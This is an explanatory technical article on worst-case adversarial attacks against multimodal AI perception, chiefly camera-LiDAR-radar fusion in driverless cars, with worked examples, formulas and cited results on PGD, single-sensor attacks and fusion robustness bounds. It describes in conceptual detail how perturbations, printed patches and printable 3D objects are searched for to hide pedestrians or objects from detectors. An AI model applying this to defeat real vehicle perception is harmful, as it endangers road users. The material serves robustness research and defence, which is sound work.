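# Unanticipated worst-case attacks on multimodal AI systems, and why adding sensors does not by itself stop them

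## Multimodal perception, sensor fusion and attacks: the basic terms

A multimodal AI system uses more than one kind of input. Driverless cars combine camera images with laser and radar measurements, and many chatbots accept pictures and sound as well as text. Engineers combine inputs partly because one can fill the gaps of another, and partly because they expect the system to keep working when one input fails. An attack on such a system is a deliberate change to its inputs, meant to produce a wrong output. A worst-case attack is the most damaging change an attacker can find by searching, rather than a random change. An unanticipated attack is of a kind the designers did not consider when they built or trained their defence. Researchers disagree about how far extra sensors protect against either kind of attack, and some of the disagreement comes from loose wording.

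### A car with three kinds of sensor

A car that has to detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead may carry a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. Each supplies a different kind of input, called a modality. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses and turns their reflections into a cloud of 3D points. The radar sends out radio waves and also measures an object's speed from the Doppler shift in the reflected signal.

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded the *nuScenes* dataset, which many later attack studies rely on, by driving two cars of this type through Boston and Singapore. Each car was a small Renault with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. The figures below are for these cars.

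| | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | flat image, 1600 × 900 pixels | up to 1.4 million 3D points a second | a few returns per object |
| Range | no fixed limit | up to 70 m | up to 250 m |
| Distance to an object | inferred | measured, to about 2 cm | measured, with a less exact position |
| Speed of an object | inferred from successive images | inferred from successive scans | measured, to about 0.1 km/h |
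| Colour, lettering, lane paint | yes | only how strongly a surface reflects | no |

How much the sensors overlap depends on what the car needs to know. The camera, LiDAR and radar can all detect a solid object 30 metres ahead. Telling whether it is a person or a post depends mostly on the camera, with some help from the shape of the LiDAR point cloud. Only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red, so the other sensors cannot check that reading. Radar is best at measuring speed, but only towards or away from the car, so it provides little information about the speed of a pedestrian crossing at a right angle. Even where sensors overlap, some may provide little data. In the nuScenes recordings, an object three metres away produces up to 12,000 LiDAR points, while an object 50 metres away produces at most ten radar returns.

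A view is one of several inputs of the same modality taken from different positions. The six cameras on the nuScenes car provide six views. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and sit 55 degrees apart, so neighbours share only about 15 degrees. In most directions, a pedestrian therefore appears in only one of the six views.

### Where the inputs meet

Sensor fusion means combining several inputs into one estimate. Designers can combine raw data, learned features or finished decisions.

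For raw data, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods for intelligent vehicles, describes the usual method for combining radar and camera. It projects the radar points onto the image using a calibration matrix, which records the sensors' relative position and orientation, and trains one network on the aligned data. The review also covers PointPainting, a camera-LiDAR method that uses a network to label every pixel in the image (road, car, person), then attaches to each LiDAR point the class scores of the pixel it lands on. Some people count this as raw-data fusion, and others put it halfway to the next level because the scores are already a network's output.

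In feature-level fusion, each sensor's input first goes through its own network, which has learned to turn it into features, long lists of numbers useful for detection. These features are often combined in a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car. Each cell holds the camera, LiDAR and radar features for one patch of road, and a single detector reads the grid and outputs a box around the pedestrian. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this grid the workhorse of current practice and recommends feature-level fusion inside one vehicle, but says no level is best for every purpose.

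Decision-level fusion runs separate detectors on the camera and LiDAR data, then uses a rule to compare their bounding boxes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes a typical rule, which projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the image and accepts a match when the two boxes overlap by more than a set fraction. The designers must also decide what to do with a box that only one detector produced.

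The words "early", "mid-level" and "late" usually stand for these levels, but authors use them loosely, so it is safer to go by what a system combines than by its label. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, call both raw-data and feature-level fusion "early". Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, use "late" for a model that joins the features of two separate encoders.

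### Scoring a detector

Most experiments on object detection report mean average precision, or mAP. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and the user ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Suppose ten pedestrians are present and eight boxes survive the threshold, six of them correct. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is then 6/8, and recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 6/10. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians and usually lets in more false boxes. Plotting precision against recall for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) for that class of object.

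"Correct" needs a definition too. On nuScenes a box counts as correct if its centre, seen from above, lies within a distance $d$ of the true centre. Caesar and colleagues chose this over the overlap of boxes because a pedestrian is so small from above that a slight position error leaves no overlap at all. They ignore the parts of the curve where precision or recall is under 10%, and average the rest over four distances and all $K$ classes. With $\text{AP}_k(d)$ for the average precision of class $k$ at a distance of $d$ metres, that gives:

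$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{AP}_k(0.5)+\text{AP}_k(1)+\text{AP}_k(2)+\text{AP}_k(4)}{4}$$

A perfect detector has an mAP of 1. Because mAP averages over thousands of objects, an attack that hides only one pedestrian barely lowers it. Hiding that pedestrian may be the attacker's only goal, so a study of such attacks also has to report the detector's confidence in the targeted object.

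### Searching for the worst input

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "adversarial example" to mean an input that stays similar to an original but changes the model's prediction to what the attacker wants. It can be a digital image with imperceptible changes to its pixels, or a physical object, such as a road sign with a few black and white stickers on it.

The perturbation budget defines "similar" by limiting how far the attacker may change the input. For images, the most common budget allows every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. A budget for stickers lets the attacker change the pixels inside a small region freely but none outside it. A LiDAR budget might limit the number of points that the attacker adds or moves. Results mean little unless they are reported with the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial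 Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which defeats any possible classifier.

With three sensors, the attacker's change has three parts, $\delta = (\delta_{\text{camera}}, \delta_{\text{LiDAR}}, \delta_{\text{radar}})$, each with its own budget. In a single-source attack, two of the parts are zero. A coordinated attack combines several parts so that the sensors all show the same false content, such as an empty road where there is a pedestrian.

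Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. Few real attackers have this, but NIST explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, but that is often enough. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target.

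The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong, and runs as follows.

1. Start from the true input $x$, plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel it gives the direction, brighter or darker, that makes the output worse.
3. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
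4. If a pixel has left the budget, put it back at the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct answer, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the putting back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

PGD can miss the most harmful change. At the same perturbation budget, one of Mądry and colleagues' models for handwritten digits kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. They also found that 100,000 restarts on a single image ended at very similar losses, which is some evidence that PGD gets close to what any gradient-based search could do. Many published tests involve no search.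 Zhou and colleagues, for example, applied blurs and lens distortions of chosen strengths to the camera images of camera-radar systems. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but a more harmful input may exist even if the system passes.

Adversarial training turns the search into a defence. At each step of training the developers run an attack such as PGD on the current model and train on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two optimisations:

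$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the worst allowed change, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model trained this way classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. On clean images it classified 87.3% correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network trained normally. The method also needs more computation, because an attack has to be run throughout training. It trains the model only against changes inside $\mathcal{S}$, so it gives no guarantee against kinds of attack that nobody included in that set.

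### Redundancy as security, and the case against it

If each of three sensors fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Many engineers apply this reasoning to attacks as well as faults. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that several modalities provide redundancy "in the face of sabotage" as well as failure and bad weather. Cheng and colleagues dispute this view, but they describe fusion as a generally recognised defence because a second modality can be used to check the first. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and found that 16 proposed a defence based on several sensors or the fusion step, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

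The opposing claim is that an attack can succeed however many sensors a system has. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Girija and colleagues, 2025) argues that a multimodal model inherits the vulnerabilities of all its modalities, so the threat grows with each one. Khan and colleagues say that attackers exploit the redundancy itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is as weak as its most vulnerable modality. Their camera-only attack cut mean average precision (mAP) from 0.824 to 0.353 on two camera-LiDAR models. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 500 papers relevant to robots and vehicles, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

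NIST calls the evidence mixed, and a small experiment shows how it can be. Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues, in *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*, trained networks to recognise a digit from a handwritten image together with a spoken recording. When the attacker could change only the image, the fused networks did at least as well as a network that had only the image. When the attacker could change both inputs, they did worse than the image-only network. Yet a network that had only the sound fell to about 60% accuracy at the smallest budget tested, 0.01, and the fused networks stayed above that level up to 0.04, even with both inputs under attack. So the second modality helped or hurt depending on what the attacker could reach and on which single-modality system one compares with. (The budgets are numerically equal for image and sound, which does not make them equal in effort.)

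A new sensor adds evidence but also gives attackers another target. The sentence "An attack can succeed whatever the number of sensors" leaves open whether the added evidence outweighs the added exposure, and people use it to make three different claims. Here $C(s)$ is the minimum amount of resources an attacker needs to defeat a system $s$, and $B$ is the amount the attacker has.

- Every system can always be defeated: $C(s) \le B$ for every $s$, however many sensors it has.
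- No number of sensors is a guarantee by itself: for any number $n$, at least one system with $n$ sensors has $C(s) \le B$. Other systems with the same number may hold out.
- More sensors never raise the attacker's cost: if $s'$ is $s$ with a sensor added, then $C(s') \le C(s)$.

The claim that every system can be defeated partly comes from the suspicion, which Mądry and colleagues mention but do not share, that adversarial examples are an inherent weakness of deep learning. NIST adds that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on. But the lack of a proof does not show that a system is insecure, and one system shown to withstand every change within a stated budget would refute the claim for that budget. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness" is much weaker. It means only that the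 number of sensors is no guarantee, so some fused systems could still be very hard to attack. The claim about cost matters most to somebody deciding whether to buy a radar. Nobody quoted here states it outright, though describing a threat that grows with each modality comes close. A single case in which an added sensor raised the cost of an attack would refute it, provided that both sides mean the same thing by cost: the size of the change, the number of sensors the attacker must reach, knowledge of the model, or money. Cheng and colleagues were considering money when they chose to attack the camera, since a printed patch is cheaper than the laser equipment or 3D-printed objects that earlier attacks on the LiDAR had needed.

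## Why protection against noise is not protection against an attacker

The calculation that three sensors will fail together one time in a million assumes that each sensor's faults are random, but an attacker chooses the faults. Two systems that handle random faults equally well can differ greatly under attack, so engineers need one measure of error for random faults and another for attacks.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

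Average-case loss is the mean loss over disturbances drawn at random from some distribution $D$. Worst-case loss is the largest loss over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For a system $f$ with input $x$ and correct answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\left[L(f(x+\delta),y)\right] \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

Researchers then average either quantity over a dataset. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) do this for an attack on one modality. For each input, they search for the most harmful allowed change to that modality, leave the others unchanged, and average the resulting losses.

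If every random disturbance lies inside $\mathcal{S}$, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average, and it can be far higher. Suppose five sensors can each report a number from −5 to +5, the correct answer is "positive", and the system answers with the sign of the mean. Four sensors report +1. The fifth breaks and reports a random number from the range, with every value equally likely. The mean turns negative only if that number is below −4, which happens one time in ten. An attacker who controls the same sensor reports −5 and causes an error every time. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 1.

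### One liar among many sensors

More sensors help against noise. Suppose each of $n$ sensors measures a true value of +1 with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2. The mean of their readings then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance that it is negative shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

If an attacker makes one sensor report $\ell$ while the other $n-1$ sensors report exactly +1, the mean is $(n-1+\ell)/n$, which is negative when $\ell < -(n-1)$.

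| Sensors | Error from noise alone | What one liar must report | One liar, reports clipped to ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | below −2 | succeeds |
| 9 | 6.7% | below −8 | fails |
| 25 | 0.6% | below −24 | fails |

If an attacked sensor can report any number, it can shift the average of all the readings by any amount, however many other sensors are working correctly. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, make this assumption because whoever controls a sensor or its communication link can send any value. Control engineers usually model disturbances as random with a known distribution or as bounded in size. The paper assumes neither about attacks and limits only the number of sensors under attack.

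Clipping changes the result. If the designer replaces any report outside −5 to +5 with the nearest limit, the liar can subtract at most 5 from the total. With six sensors the mean is then exactly zero at worst, and from seven on it stays positive. An attacker who could defeat five clipped sensors by controlling one needs to control two once there are seven. So more sensors can raise the attacker's cost, at least if cost means the number of sensors to take over, but here they do so only because the designer limited what each one can contribute. (The median also resists a single extreme report.)

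Noise and an attack together can cause more errors than noise alone. If an attacker makes one of seven clipped sensors report −5 and the other six are only noisy, the system errs more than 40% of the time, compared with about 9% from noise alone. With 25 sensors, one attacked sensor raises the error rate from 0.6% to about 2.6%.

### Many small changes that add up

A camera is one sensor, but it supplies many numbers, and an attacker may be able to change all of them slightly. Suppose a system adds up $d$ inputs and detects a pedestrian if the total is positive. Random noise adds $+e$ or $-e$ to each input. Most of these changes cancel, so the total typically moves by about $e\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who gives every change the same sign moves the total by $e\,d$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times as much. This ratio is 100 for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels ($d = 10{,}000$) and 1,200 for the 1600 ×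 900 pixels of a nuScenes camera.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $e = 0.01$, random noise moves the total by about 1. If the undisturbed total is 5, the noise causes an error about once in 3.5 million draws, so an engineer who tried a million draws would probably see no errors. To cause the same error, an attacker needs to change each input by only slightly more than 0.0005, a twentieth of the size of the noise.

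Suppose the designer adds a second sensor that the attacker can't reach, and it contributes another 5 to the total. Noise in the first sensor then causes an error about once in $10^{23}$ draws. The attacker has to double the change to each input, from 0.0005 to 0.001. A designer who judged the second sensor by its effect on noise would greatly overestimate how much harder it makes the attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this adding-up of tiny changes to explain why even simple linear models are open to attack. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, to alter a linear classifier's output, noise in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest change that would do so. For an attacker confined to $m$ randomly chosen directions, the factor is about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker with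 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times the smallest one. The results extend to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes is flat enough, and the estimates closely matched the behaviour of the deep networks they tested.

The linear picture does not fully describe real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output is significantly less linear along an attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the 2014 explanation assumed. This finding and the 2016 theorem can both be true, because the theorem requires a fairly flat boundary, not a linear output. But the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is only a guide to the size of the gap, which still has to be measured for each system.

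### From noise in one sensor to an attack on one sensor

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, studied a case between noise and an attack. They asked how a fusion model performs when noise affects only one input, the one whose failure does the most harm.

Their mathematical model has two sources. Source 1 carries private information $z_1$, source 2 carries private information $z_2$, and both carry the shared information $z_3$. The quantity to predict is

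$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

A fusion model can read $z_3$ from either source. It gives the copy in source 1 a weight $g_1$ and the copy in source 2 a weight $g_2$, and any pair with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ predicts $y$ perfectly on clean data. Training on clean data therefore gives no reason to prefer one split over another, even though they differ a lot under noise. If only source $i$ is noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each component, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\beta_i^2 + g_i^2)$. Here are the errors for $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 3$ and $\beta_3 = 4$, in multiples of $\sigma^2$:

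| Weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The usual way to train for robustness is to add noise to all inputs at once, which leads to the even split. The even split is best when both sources are noisy, but when only source 2 is noisy, it gives an error of 13, while a different split would have given 10. Kim and Ghosh proved that in this model, training on noise in both sources never gives a smaller worst single-source error than training to minimize that error directly, and often gives a larger one.

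They turned this into a training method for AVOD, a network that detects cars in 3D from camera images and LiDAR. At every second step, the method adds random noise to one sensor at a time and trains on whichever version gives the larger loss. The other steps use clean data. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness.

For the easiest cars in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the ordinary AVOD had an average precision (AP) of 76.4% on clean data. With noise in only one sensor, whichever hurt more, AP fell to 47.4%. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised that to 61.5%, and the new method raised it to 71.7%, with clean AP almost unchanged. On moderately difficult cars, however, clean AP dropped from 72.7% to 67.1%. Changing the network's design also helped. A fusion layer that learned which camera and LiDAR features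 to mix reached 62.0% on the easiest cars under single-sensor noise without any noisy training. With that layer, training with noise in both sensors reached 74.2% on those cars, compared with 68.2% for the new method.

These experiments consider the worst case for which sensor fails, but only the average case for how it fails. The worst case for how it fails can give quite different results. Suppose one source has 10,000 inputs with a weight of 0.01 each, and another has a single input with a weight of 1. Random noise of equal size in every input moves the output equally in both cases, because the effect depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for each source. The effect of an attack depends on the sum of their absolute values, which is 100 for the first source and 1 for the second. A designer who balanced the two sources against noise would leave the first a hundred times more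 exposed than the second to an attack of the same size per input.

In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh define the missing version, with a second maximum over the changes to the chosen source, and analyse it for a linear classifier. They conclude that training against attacks on both sources at once can give the best possible protection against an attack on one, if the private contributions of the sources do not differ by more than the shared contribution. Such training does not guarantee that protection. With the weights in the table, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ on both sources moves the score by $8\varepsilon$ for every split shown. Training against it therefore gives no reason to choose the split of 3 and 1, where an attack on a single source moves the score by at most $4\varepsilon$, over 0 and 4, where such an attack can move the score by up to $7\varepsilon$.

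They left attacks on AVOD for later work. The paper's NeurIPS (2019) review also questioned whether the method would work in cases more complex than two sources. Yang and colleagues later ran the attacks with three modalities and found that one attacked modality could outweigh two clean ones.

### Random corruption and optimised attacks on the same model

Recent tests of fusion models often measure only average performance. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026), for example, applies eight kinds of corruption to camera and LiDAR data at three severities, with a fixed random seed so that every model faces the same corrupted samples. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the test does not search for a worst case, and neither did Zhou and colleagues when they applied blurs.

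Testing one model against both corruption and attacks does not by itself make the results comparable. The dimension argument predicts a very large gap between the effects of noise and attacks when the changes are equal in size, but corruption tests often use changes that anyone would notice. Kim and Ghosh's pixel noise was more than 20 times as large as the limit of 8 brightness levels in Mądry and colleagues' attacks on small photographs. We can learn little from a model's scores under fog and under a search such as PGD about which is the greater danger unless the study also matches the sizes of the changes or the effort of producing them.

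Fusion can even help more against an attack than against noise. *TriFusion-AE* (2025) compares a network that fuses language, depth and LiDAR data with a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. It measures how fast each network's error grows as the disturbance gets stronger. Under random noise, the error grew about 10% more slowly in the fused network than in the plain one (56.39 against 62.70). Under the PGD attack, it grew about 83% more slowly (1.23 against 7.05). The noise and PGD figures use different scales, so the higher noise figures do not mean that noise is worse than PGD. This is one small study, but it shows that extra modalities can help against attacks as well as accidents.

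Worst-case loss is also much harder to measure than an average, because a search can miss the most harmful input. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three standard attacks on 18 models that answer questions about images, then added two designed around weaknesses that the first three had revealed. The share of previously correct answers that at least one attack could overturn rose by 10.6 to 25.1 percentage points, depending on how deeply the models mixed image and text. Part of the rise came from a better search with the same perturbation budget. For the models that mixed image and text most deeply, 24.6% of the examples survived both standard pixel attacks but failed under the new pixel attack.

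### Are worst cases too rare to matter?

For accidents, whether an input that turns up once in 3.5 million draws deserves much engineering effort depends on exposure. A car that processes ten images a second gets through 3.5 million in about four days of continuous driving. For attacks, rarity is the wrong measure. In the linear example, random noise would match the attacker's exact pattern of 10,000 signs with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, but an attacker who knows the weights can write the pattern down directly. For a neural network, the attacker can get the signs from the gradient.

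The objection is stronger when it concerns what an attacker can physically produce. Changing every pixel by 0.0005 requires access to the image data after the camera has recorded it. A printed sticker can change only part of the picture, but in the linear example, changing 100 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.05 each changes the total by the same amount.

A physical attacker also has no control over the distance, the viewing angle or the light, so the attack has to work across many situations. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), the researchers wanted an object that they could 3D-print and place on a road. They added a term to the search to keep the shape printable, and randomly turned and shifted the object during the search. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, put the problem in a single formula, slightly simplified here:

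$$\min_{G\in\Omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\ell\left(F(x_u(G))\right)\right]$$

$G$ is the object, $\Omega$ is the set of permitted changes to its colour and shape, and $u$ is a situation in which the car encounters it. $F$ is the detector, and $\ell$ is low when the detector misses the object. The attacker chooses the object that does the most damage on average across situations. This object may do less damage in any one scene than an attack made for that scene, but the attacker has to make it only once.

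Cui and colleagues had full access to the detectors and inserted a computer-generated traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, at 919 placements in 436 scenes. They kept some placements out of the search and used them for the final test. Cheng and colleagues also worked mostly digitally or in simulation, and in their physical trials they mounted a camera on a tripod on a closed road instead of using a car. These results show that a search can find harmful inputs, but they are weaker evidence of how often a printed patch or a painted cone would fool a moving car.

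## How an attack on one sensor can overturn the fused result

Printing a patch for a camera is much easier than deceiving a camera, a LiDAR and a radar at once. Researchers have therefore asked how much damage an attacker can do through one modality while every other input stays correct.

Consider a system $f$ with $k$ modalities $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and a correct answer $y$, and let $x_{-i}$ stand for all the inputs except $x_i$. Yang, Lin and colleagues define a single-source attack on modality $i$ as the change that solves

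$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\left(f(x_i+\delta,\,x_{-i}),\,y\right)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget. An attacker who can reach any one of the sensors will also choose which one to attack, so the relevant measure is the system's performance when its weakest modality is under attack. The other $k-1$ inputs are still correct. If they contain enough information for the right answer and the system still gets it wrong, the fault is in how it combines its inputs.

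### How one disturbed feature spreads

Cheng and colleagues explain the mechanism with a very small network. The camera image yields two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the LiDAR data yields three, $b_1$ to $b_3$. The next layer computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of all five:

$$h_i = w_{i1}a_1 + w_{i2}a_2 + w_{i3}b_1 + w_{i4}b_2 + w_{i5}b_3$$

If a patch in the image shifts $a_1$ by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes $h_i + w_{i1}\Delta$. The LiDAR features have not changed, but the later layers receive only the three sums, and the attacker has shifted every sum in which $a_1$ has a nonzero weight. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian when $h_1$ is positive, and that the LiDAR normally contributes +4 and the camera +2. An attacker who pushes the camera's contribution down to −5 hides the pedestrian, because $h_1$ falls to −1 even though the LiDAR still contributes +4.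 Clipping protected the average of seven sensors from one false reading, but an ordinary fusion layer sets no fixed limit on what one modality can contribute.

With decision-level fusion, a disturbed image affects only the camera's own detector, so the outcome depends on how much weight the fusion rule gives that detector. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses decision-level fusion. Earlier researchers defeated it by attacking only the LiDAR, and Cheng and colleagues attribute that attack's success to the greater weight Apollo gave to LiDAR results.

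### A bound on the smallest successful change

The damage therefore depends on how far an attacker can move a modality's features and on how heavily the system weighs them. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, turned these two quantities into a guarantee. They consider a classifier with two modalities, in which each modality has its own encoder (a network that turns the input into features) and a linear final layer adds up the weighted features to give every class a score. Let $j$ be the wrong class that comes closest to beating the correct class $y$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ is then

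$$h_y - h_j = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

- $\zeta_m$ is the margin of modality $m$, the distance between its features and the boundary at which that modality alone would favour neither class.
- $c_m$ is the weight of modality $m$, which determines how much a change in its margin changes the lead.
- $\beta$ is a constant that does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot affect it.

They also define a sensitivity $\tau_m$, the most that the margin can change for each unit of change in the input. A change of size $r$ to modality $m$ can therefore reduce the lead by at most $c_m\tau_m r$. To cause an error, the attacker has to bring the lead down to zero, which requires

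$$r \ge \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_m\tau_m}$$

The numerator is the same whichever modality the attacker chooses. The weakest modality is the one with the largest product of weight and sensitivity.

Suppose $\beta$ is zero and every margin is 1. Modality 1 has a weight of 3 and a sensitivity of 4, and modality 2 has a weight of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. The table gives the bound for an attack on each modality, first with only these two modalities and then with a third added.

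| System | Attack on 1 | Attack on 2 | Attack on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities 1 and 2 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/1 = 4 | |
| Third modality with $c = 1$, $\tau = 1$ | 5/12 = 0.42 | 5/1 = 5 | 5/1 = 5 |
| Third modality with $c = 3$, $\tau = 8$ | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/1 = 7 | 7/24 = 0.29 |

A third modality with low sensitivity raises the weakest bound from 0.33 to 0.42, because it adds to the lead the attacker must overcome and is itself hard to attack. A sensitive third modality adds even more to the lead, which makes modality 1 harder to attack. But the attacker can target modality 3 instead, where the bound is only 0.29.

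If the lead is $S$ and the largest existing product of weight and sensitivity is $\eta$, a new modality that adds $s$ to the lead lowers the weakest bound only if its own product exceeds $\eta(1 + s/S)$. In the example, this threshold is $12 \times 1.75 = 21$, so a new modality with a weight of 3 lowers the bound only if its sensitivity is above 7.

The theorem covers two modalities and a linear final layer. The reasoning also works for three modalities, because their contributions to the lead still add up, but the paper does not extend the theorem to that case. Most object detectors have nonlinear layers after the fusion, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

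A lower bound guarantees only that smaller changes fail. Larger ones may fail too, because there may be no change that moves the margin as fast as $\tau$ allows. A drop in the bound from 0.33 to 0.29 therefore weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily make the system easier to attack. The theorem measures a change by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which again does not make changes to images and sound comparable.

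### Why training can favour the wrong modality

Training often leads a model to rely mainly on whichever modality is easiest to learn from, which Yang, Wei and colleagues call modality preference. This happens partly because all the encoders share one loss. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the correction that reaches each encoder is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In a model that uses sound and images, if the sound alone brings $p$ to 0.98, the image encoder receives a correction 1/25 as large as it would at $p = 0.5$. It may then learn little, even if the images contain useful information.

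This affects the bound in two ways. The neglected modality has a smaller margin than it could have had, which reduces the lead, and the preferred modality has a larger weight, so any disturbance in it changes the fused result more. The preferred modality can also be the more fragile one, because ordinary training on clean data rewards a modality for being informative, regardless of how easily an attacker can disturb it.

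Modality 1 in the example is such a case. Its bound would be 1/4 = 0.25 if it were the only input, while modality 2 alone would have a bound of 1. The fused system's bound of 0.33 is only a third of modality 2's bound alone. Swapping the weights, to 1 for modality 1 and 3 for modality 2, raises the weakest bound to 1. Weights of 1 and 4 raise both bounds to 1.25, which is better than either modality could do alone.

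Those last weights are the best possible ones for this example, since they make the products $c_m\tau_m$ equal. In general the weakest bound is then

$$\frac{\zeta_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{\zeta_2}{\tau_2} + \dots$$

Each modality adds its own bound to the total. Even the sensitive third modality would add 1/8 if its weight were low enough, so the harm it did in the table came from its weight of 3. This suggests that an extra sensor need never make a single-source attack easier, as long as it favours the correct answer and the designer can choose the weights freely. But sensitivity varies from input to input, whereas a trained model of this kind has fixed weights for each pair of classes. Changing the weights can also make the model less accurate on clean data. (Yang, Wei and colleagues built a training method that adjusts margins and weights together.)

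Part of the evidence that this matters comes from Kinetics Sounds, a dataset of video clips with sound. At the same attack size, PGD attacks reduced accuracy more when they changed the sound than when they changed the images. This pattern, which fits the proposed explanation, held for ordinary training and for three existing methods of robust training.

### Two clean inputs against one attacked input

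A system with only two modalities may be unable to tell which one is wrong when they disagree. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore tested models with three, so that the clean inputs always outnumbered the attacked one. The tasks were to name the action in a kitchen video, to detect cars in the KITTI driving recordings, and to decide whether a speaker in a filmed movie review was positive or negative. The models joined the features from all three modalities and had no defence.

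The attack on images, depth maps and sound was PGD with ten steps. It could change the kitchen videos by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels and the driving data by up to 16. For text, the attacker replaced one word per sentence. The last column gives the score of a separate model trained without the attacked modality.

| Task | Attacked modality | No attack | Under attack | Without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
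| Action (accuracy) | images | 30.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| | motion between frames | 30.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| | sound | 30.2% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Cars (average precision) | camera image | 93.5% | 14.3% | 90.4% |
| | depth from LiDAR | 93.5% | 1.58% | 93.2% |
| | depth from stereo cameras | 93.5% | 3.57% | 92.8% |
| Positive or negative (accuracy) | sound | 79.8% | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| | video | 79.8% | 51.2% | 73.4% |
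| | text | 79.8% | 39.5% | 69.8% |

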